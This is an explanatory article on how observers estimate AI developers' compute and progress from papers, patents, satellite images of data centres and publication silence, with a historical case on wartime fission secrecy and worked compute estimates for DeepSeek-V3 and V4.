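# Monitoring the AI race through papers, patents and satellite images of data centres

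## What outsiders want to know about an AI developer, and what they can see

Monitoring the AI race means working out from outside how far a company or country has come in artificial intelligence and what resources it has. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China. They rarely disclose which chips they run, so outsiders rely on signals. A signal is anything they can observe that bears on a developer's work, such as a research paper, a patent filing or a satellite picture of cooling machines beside a data centre in Nebraska.

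Observers use papers, patents and satellite images to estimate an AI developer's progress and resources. Progress is what the developer's AI systems can do, and resources are the chips, power, money and people it has. Often an observer can estimate only one of the two, and inferring the other from it is unreliable.

### Chips, data centres and power

Current AI systems run on AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. In training, the chips build a model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. Both use computing power, or compute. Analysts measure the total compute used in a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and the capacity of a building full of chips in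 FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI. An H100 has a theoretical peak of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these operations per second. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as high, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes data on AI, and its estimates are the source of much of what the public knows about developers' compute.

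A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. An AI data centre uses far more power in the same space than an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly uses 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack the cabinet this tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. The electricity turns into heat, and air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The water flows out to air-cooled chillers, which blow air across refrigerator coils, or to cooling towers, which let some of it evaporate. This equipment has to stand outdoors, beside the building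 or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electric power available to the computing equipment. The site needs more power than this in total because of cooling and electrical losses. Peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE, is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, according to its *Methodology*. A site with 1,000 MW of total power draws enough electricity for around a million American homes.

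### Progress and resources

Progress is the easier of the two to observe once a system is on the market. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that outsiders can test a deployed system or look at its economic effects, but they need spies, leaks or whistleblowers to learn what a secret project can do. For released models, Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

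The table sets that index beside the compute estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Best index score among models out by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
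| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 146.9 (Grok 4) |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rank in the same order by compute and by score. Meta is the exception, scoring 14 points below SpaceXAI, which had about 60% as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the best models on the index have gained roughly 14 points per year since September 2024. Timing explains some of the gap, because chips that a developer has in December can only help models released afterwards. Meta's score dates from April 2025, and its next model on the index, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later.

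Developers with fewer chips can also keep up with richer ones. Epoch AI believes that the five companies in the table had more compute than any other AI developer in 2025 and 2026. Yet Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3, against 154.3 for the model Meta had released a week earlier. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it is safer to treat the two as level. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers who let anyone download their models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks, which may inflate the scores of models such as Kimi K3. The ranking is different again on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of competing models. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The gaps are too small for the exact order to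 mean much, and a reader could not infer the compute ranking from these scores.

AI developers don't always own the chips they use, or use all the chips their parent companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used slightly under half of that, with the rest going to cloud customers and Google's other services. If so, attributing all of Google's compute to DeepMind would overstate how much it uses by about a factor of two.

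Developers also divide the compute they use among different purposes. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for around a billion users. Outsiders seldom get even that much detail. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that estimates based on spending do not show how a company divides its compute among particular tasks.

Inferring a developer's resources from its models is no safer. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares three companies' spending on the training runs that produced their released models with their total spending on R&D compute. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. An outsider who knew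 only the cost of the final runs would have to multiply it by about ten to get OpenAI's R&D compute spending and by about four and a half to get MiniMax's, and could not tell which factor applied.

A company behind the frontier may need less experimentation because it can learn from others' publications or train on the output of their models. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this idea, but Z.ai's is not. Epoch AI rightly draws no conclusion from only three companies.

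### From signal to estimate

Each signal reaches progress or resources through a chain of inference, and each link adds an assumption.

A technical report, the paper a developer publishes to describe a model it has built, may set out the method in full. If it also gives the chip-hours, or the size of the model and of its training data, a reader can work out the training compute. To estimate the cost from that, Epoch AI's analysts divide the total FLOP by the speed the chips actually reach, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by a rental price. For most kinds of training, they estimate that the actual speed is usually between 15% and 35% of the peak on the data sheet, and the price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. Across these ranges, the estimated cost of the same training run varies by a factor of nearly five.

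A patent filing tells a reader mainly about research direction: a company that applies for patents on some technique has, or had, people working on it. Some economists go further and treat patents as a measure of capability. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* counts the AI patents of listed Chinese firms, which *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) picks out by the classification codes on each filing. A firm's stock of AI knowledge in a given year is

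stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + new applications this year,

where δ is the rate at which old knowledge loses its value. The case for this measure is that patents are steadier and more direct evidence than job advertisements or surveys. But it assumes that the codes catch the right filings and that one filing is worth as much as another, and a firm that keeps its best ideas secret gets no credit for them.

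The longest chain of inference starts from a satellite image. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. They use a statistical model to estimate cooling capacity from the type, number and size of such units, assuming that the units perform like the products in manufacturers' catalogues. From that, they estimate IT power using a typical ratio of cooling to computing. With the help of regulatory filings, they estimate 237 MW for the whole site.

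To estimate computing capacity from power, the analysts have to decide which chips are inside. They infer a mix of four of Google's own types from what Google probably owned at the time, generally allowing three months between a chip's sale and its installation. They then use the data sheets to calculate a capacity of 199,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

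A data centre with more power can have less computing capacity, depending on its chips. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. Yet Epoch AI credits New Carlisle with 818,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and Abilene with 1,019,000, because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation.

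In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from a satellite image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* grants that satellite images can't show what is under a roof, but argues that the equipment outside still supports broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are fairly close. They differ on how rough an estimate can be and still be useful, which depends on who is asking.

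### The observers and their questions

Research institutes such as Epoch AI and the Federation publish for citizens and policymakers. They want to know how fast the build-out is going and whether companies' accounts of it are true. Journalists look for sites and contracts that companies have not announced. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, and estimates of Anthropic's compute draw directly on The Information's reporting on the company's cloud bills.

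Investors want early evidence of construction and activity. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells companies a data-centre model that draws partly on satellite images. The London company SatVu has sought hedge funds and commodity traders as customers for its thermal images, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

Rival companies watch one another. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own 1.9 GW. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year, however, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. It still bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity on the memo, but gives a wide range (1.0 to 1.9 GW) because OpenAI had its own reasons for writing the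 memo.

Governments care about military and economic competition and about the load on their power grids. If states ever agree to limit AI, they will also want to know whether others are hiding data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using satellite images and open sources to choose which sites to inspect.

How much any of these people can rely on a signal depends on its delay, its coverage of the field, the size of its error, and how much the observed party controls it.

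Some sources give earlier information than others. A building permit can appear before construction begins, though plans change. A satellite image is current on the day it is taken, but clouds can block the view, free archives of sharp images mostly hold older ones, and a recent sharp image costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. A technical report appears after training is over, and patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing.

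Incomplete coverage is easy to overlook, because whatever an observer has missed does not appear in the data. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By late 2026 the hub covered 99 sites, still mostly American, with an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%, so Epoch AI does not know precisely how much it is missing. Research papers also give incomplete coverage. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of AI chips in research papers will rise 10.7% in 2026, and warns that this does not mean the frontier laboratories have become more open.

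Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means about an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Uncertainty about the site's chips and users is additional. These figures are for capacity, and actual consumption averages 60–80% of that.

The signals differ most in how much control a company has over them. A company can hardly hide a field of chillers, but it can build in ways that reveal less. Amazon's standard halls, for example, show no obvious fans from above and can still house tens of thousands of its chips. A company can also keep its rental contracts confidential and choose which benchmark results to release. It has full control over its papers, because it can stop publishing them.

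## When research stops being published: nuclear fission in 1942 and AI laboratories today

When a developer stops publishing, outsiders may draw conclusions from the silence. The best-known example dates from the Second World War and concerns nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If enough of them do, they sustain a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb.

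### Flyorov's letter

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) discovered in 1940, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After the German invasion of June 1941, he trained as an air force engineer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed foreign research on uranium in his spare moments at the front and found that the articles had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb.

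Flyorov sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. He warned that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Accounts differ on how long fission results had been missing from the journals. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) says that Flyorov could find no new results in American, British or German journals after the autumn of 1941. The Linda Hall Library puts the gap at two years. The longer gap fits better with the fact that physicists in the United States began to withhold fission papers systematically in the summer of 1940.

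Flyorov's letter probably changed little. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, dates the letter to April 1942 and says it is unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. The museum is unsure that Stalin ever saw it. By then the Soviet government had better evidence. In September 1941 an agent in London had reported on a British meeting that concluded a bomb was feasible within two years, and in March 1942 the security chief, Lavrenti Beria, sent Stalin a summary of the British work. Shamberg treats the letter as one more addition to many intelligence reports. Stalin had dismissed the first of these reports as disinformation meant to divert Soviet resources from the war. The lack of fission papers in the journals was at least separate evidence, since it did not depend on an agent's honesty.

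Leonid Kvasnikov, an intelligence officer, noticed the same gap and made more practical use of it by asking Soviet intelligence stations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was being done. He treated the silence as a reason to look for better evidence, and it didn't justify much more than that.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States but only partly right about Germany. German scientists were also withholding their fission work, but a Soviet mission to Germany that Flyorov joined in 1945 found that their project had not got very far. Missing papers can point to secret work, but they do not show how well it is going.

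### How the papers came to stop

The American silence began with physicists rather than the government. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Szilard had patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unreceptive because they found scientific secrecy repugnant and thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time.

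News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had found that fission releases neutrons, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to ask the journal to delay publication.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The plan depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

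Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published. His group had also seen an American news release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany who had read it wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

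The plan succeeded a year later, in a looser form. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi, urged by a senior colleague, withheld his measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons and so can be used to slow them down in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. Then, in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step of Turner's process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and within weeks his committee was deciding what American physicists could publish about it.

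The committee's silence gave Flyorov his clue, but the withheld papers would have given him and others far more information. German scientists made their own measurement of carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Soviet scientists also did not seriously consider carbon at first. After the war, the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

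### What silence is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a silence should move an observer. Let S be silence and W a secret weapons programme. Then

P(W given S) = P(S given W) × P(W) / [P(S given W) × P(W) + P(S given no W) × P(no W)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that a country has a secret programme at 10% before looking at the journals. Researchers would stop publishing in 90% of countries with a programme and 30% of countries without one. Of 100 such countries, 10 would have a programme, and researchers would stop publishing in 9 of those. They would also stop, for other reasons, in 27 of the 90 countries without a programme. Since 9 of the 36 countries where publication stopped have a programme, the observer's estimate for a country that stops publishing rises from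 10% to 25%.

The result depends heavily on how common silence is when there is nothing to hide. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance of silence without a secret programme | Probability of a programme once silence is observed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row the observer has learned nothing, because silence is equally likely either way.

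Flyorov's inference was strong because physicists in the 1930s published almost everything, and quickly. But after war began in September 1939, British, French and German scientists withheld anything remotely of military interest, so missing fission papers from those countries were weaker evidence of a bomb programme. The United States was still neutral when Breit's committee began its work, so the gap in American papers was stronger evidence. Even so, a reader who deduced a large American bomb programme in the summer of 1940 would have been too early, because the physicists were censoring themselves and the government's uranium committee had done almost nothing.

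The same reasoning would have failed if applied to the Soviet Union. Soviet fission research stopped when Germany invaded, because physicists joined the army or turned to urgent work such as protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign reader who took the lack of new Soviet results in 1942 as a sign of a secret bomb project would have been wrong, since Stalin's government did not set one up until February 1943.

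A missing reply is even weaker evidence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. Another possible reason for the silence, according to the blog, is that Americans did not want to correspond with Stalin's scientists after he signed a pact with Hitler in 1939.

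### Silence at AI laboratories

The leading AI companies are likely to stop publishing even when they have no special secret to protect, because they sell their models and a rival can use a published method within months.

OpenAI's reports show the change. Its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and its training compute as about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gave neither figure. It also did not disclose the architecture (the design of the network), the hardware, the training method or how OpenAI had assembled the training data. Its only compute figure was that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Readers cannot convert that fraction into FLOP without the total.

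The GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the weightier reason for the time being. So OpenAI itself gave an ordinary commercial explanation for the silence. Flyorov had to infer that a programme existed, whereas readers of the GPT-4 report already knew about the model but could no longer work out what it had cost. They could still test its abilities, so the report hid OpenAI's resources more than its progress.

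Google DeepMind also began to withhold research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most of today's language models are based on.

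Under such an embargo, an outsider should expect gaps of a few months in what DeepMind publishes on a topic, whether or not it has found anything. A gap of two years would be stronger evidence of a discovery, particularly if the same team kept publishing on related subjects. It is most useful to compare a developer's publications with its own past practice. DeepSeek, for instance, has published unusually full accounts of its training, so an omission from its next report would be more informative than another report from OpenAI with few details. Even then, the most likely explanations would include a change of business strategy or pressure from its government.

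Companies across the AI industry are withholding more information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to changes the researchers made to their questions between the two editions. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Low scores are not a reliable sign of hidden breakthroughs, because Midjourney scored below OpenAI and Google, which seem more likely to have them.

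AI companies probably belong in the lower rows of the table. Their silence should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether they have a secret advance. It does make estimates of their resources less certain, because without published figures outsiders must infer compute from chips, power and cloud bills.

### Papers from a model nobody else can use

A company can also publish a system's output without releasing the system. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, all written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

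This is better evidence of progress than any halt in publication. A correct proof of a hard theorem is difficult to find but comparatively easy to check, and checking it does not require trusting OpenAI. When a Lean proof passes, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement the computer verified may be weaker than the claim in the manuscript, or subtly different from it. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the result is new and important. If even a few dozen manuscripts pass all these tests, they show that OpenAI has a system that can do original mathematics on some problems, either alone or with people.

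The figure of 722 is much weaker evidence. It counts the manuscripts the model wrote, and nobody will know how many contain correct proofs until the rest have been checked. The success rate of the checked manuscripts may not apply to the others, since the results that are easiest to formalise may also be the most likely to be right.

A collection of finished papers does not show how often the model failed, either. Suppose all 722 results were correct. To take two hypothetical totals, the model would have solved 72% of the problems if it had tried 1,000, but only 0.7% if it had tried 100,000. The papers would look the same in both cases, but the model with the higher success rate would be much more useful to a working mathematician.

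Resources are just as hard to infer. A proof does not show how much compute went into finding it, or how much people helped by choosing problems and discarding bad attempts. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof and the model can try again after each failure. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do work such as running a laboratory or a company, where mistakes take longer to show.

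The manuscripts show that OpenAI had the model by 6 October 2026, but not how long the company had already been using it or whether a rival has something similar and has chosen not to publish.

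## Working out compute from a technical report: DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a language model with 671 billion parameters. It gives the size of the training data in tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model processes), the type of chip and the hours of use. Unlike readers of the GPT-4 report, its readers can work out the model's training compute, and they can do so in two ways and compare the answers.

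### Six operations per parameter and token

The first method is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations. The chip then works backwards through the network to find how to reduce the error, which takes two more calculations of the same size in each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the chip can continue to the previous layer, and the other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. These add four operations, for a total of six. DeepSeek's report lists the same three multiplications, one forward and two backward.

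For example, a layer that turns three inputs into two outputs has six parameters, one for each input-output pair. The forward pass takes six multiplications and six additions, and the backward pass takes twice as many of each. That makes 36 operations, or six per parameter.

The rule counts only active parameters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, plus one that every token uses. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters therefore work on any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the sum is

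6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This is about ten times the training compute of GPT-3. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would make the estimate 18 times too high.

The rule leaves out some of the work, such as attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Using the paper's figure raises the total by 13%, to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is a small difference for an outside estimate in AI.

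### Checking the answer with chip-hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with American export rules. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have done 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The first method gave 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which implies a utilisation of about 35%. That is high but believable, at the top of the range that Epoch AI assumes for most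 training.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek later reported that each chip had reached a measured 385 trillion operations per second on V3, or 38.94% of the 16-bit peak (43.73% under a convention that also counts attention work the model doesn't need). Over the reported chip-hours, that rate comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same total that their per-token figure gives. The cluster of 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, training on the full dataset would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the technical report's figure almost exactly.

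The choice of peak changes the utilisation without changing the compute. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and the run's utilisation against that peak is 17%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* arrived at about 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. Neither peak is exactly right, since DeepSeek kept attention and some other steps at higher precision. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and mixed the two, combining a utilisation of 35% with the 8-bit peak, would estimate V3's compute at twice the true figure.

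An implausible utilisation would have been a sign that something in the report was wrong. The table shows the utilisation a reader would have calculated if DeepSeek had reported different chip-hours for the same model and data.

| Pre-training chip-hours | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 26.64 million | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 2.664 million (as reported) | 35% | 17% |
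| 1.332 million | 69% | 35% |
| 266,400 | 346% | 173% |

The last row is physically impossible, so DeepSeek would have had to be hiding chip-hours or exaggerating the size of the model or its data. In the first row, the chips would have been almost idle, and a reader would suspect that the hours included failed attempts or training on far more data than reported. The third row would look like very good engineering, so a company that reported only half its true hours could have gone undetected. Utilisation would have exceeded 100% of the 8-bit peak only if the company had understated its hours by a factor of about six or more.

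All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that the account is consistent but doesn't prove it true. Outsiders can check the parameter count by downloading the model, but they can't check the number of training tokens or GPU hours. Some people doubted the compute figure because V3 did much better on benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice as much compute. Epoch AI didn't find this especially puzzling, since the older model lacked many of V3's design improvements.

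### The $5.576 million

The most famous number in the report is the training cost, $5.576 million. DeepSeek got it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The hours consist of the 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant.

DeepSeek used its own cluster, so nobody paid this bill, which is roughly what renting the same hours would have cost. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Epoch AI uses, the rental would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Building such a cluster costs far more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a comparable network for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, excluding the chips.

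The figure also covers only the final training of one model. It excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", in which engineers change or remove one component to see whether it matters. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering, to teach V3 during post-training, but the cost table has no entry for training that R1 model.

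The cost of the excluded work is unknown. If final training made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending as Epoch AI found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, $5.576 million of final training would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. This is only a rough indication of scale, because DeepSeek may not resemble any of the three and it trained other models in the same period.

### How people read the figure

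The small number of chip-hours impressed early readers. In *DeepSeek v3*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many, and concluded that a leading model could now be trained for under $6 million. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, says that such numbers made Meta look wasteful.

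The rule of six explains nearly the whole gap. The two models were trained on about the same amount of text, but Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's. The saving came from V3's design, which produced a comparable or better model with far less arithmetic per token. The design was an achievement, and DeepSeek had published enough for rivals to copy much of it.

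A month later, in January 2025, DeepSeek launched a free AI assistant that it said ran at a fraction of the usual cost. The launch set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* traces the panic to a comparison between DeepSeek's figure and remarks by two American executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that models typically cost $100 million and that upcoming ones would cost closer to $1 billion. Neither had explained what his figure included. If either figure covered staff, experiments or the purchase of chips, it would not be comparable with DeepSeek's.

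Some of the coverage got the number wrong. Benzinga's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Says China Put Profits Over Innovation* said the company had spent just $5.6 million on chips, but that figure is the notional cost of renting them for two months. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* dismissed as hype a new consensus that DeepSeek was so efficient that the world had built far too much computing capacity. A reader could have avoided most of these errors by reading the sentence after the cost table.

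Others thought DeepSeek was hiding its true costs. V3's chip-hours and token count are consistent with each other and with later measurements of speed. This is better evidence for V3's figures than R1's peer review, because reviewers can ask whether the numbers in a paper fit together but don't normally audit a company's chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* therefore went too far in considering the company vindicated once R1 became the first large language model to pass peer review.

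### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek previewed its next large model, V4, in April 2026, in a larger version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), again gives the information needed for the first method.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
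| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. The second method doesn't work for V4-Pro, because the abstract, introduction and pre-training chapter of its report give no chip-hours, cluster size or cost. The omission is notable because DeepSeek put the chip-hours in the abstract of the V3 report. One possible reason is that chip-hours mean little unless the developer names the chips, and the choice between Nvidia and Chinese hardware was a delicate subject after three more rounds of argument over export controls.

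The figure for V4-Pro is probably too low, too, because the rule doesn't count all the work that went into the model. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version while training V3, but it did with V4 after what it calls notable instability, and the 33 trillion tokens may not include the work it threw away. A method it devised to steady the training added about 20% to the running time whenever it was switched on. In post-training, DeepSeek built separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into one model.

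Post-training can also improve a model a good deal without changing the compute estimate. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same size and design. According to the analyst Ryan Cunningham in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), the company claimed that the update clearly beat the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agentic tests. The rule gives the same compute estimate for the old and new versions of V4-Flash.

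### How many chips DeepSeek has

Outsiders had long suspected that DeepSeek owned far more than the 2,048 chips it used to train V3. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis's best guess was upwards of 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. A fleet that large was plausible because DeepSeek had access to the computing clusters of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it.

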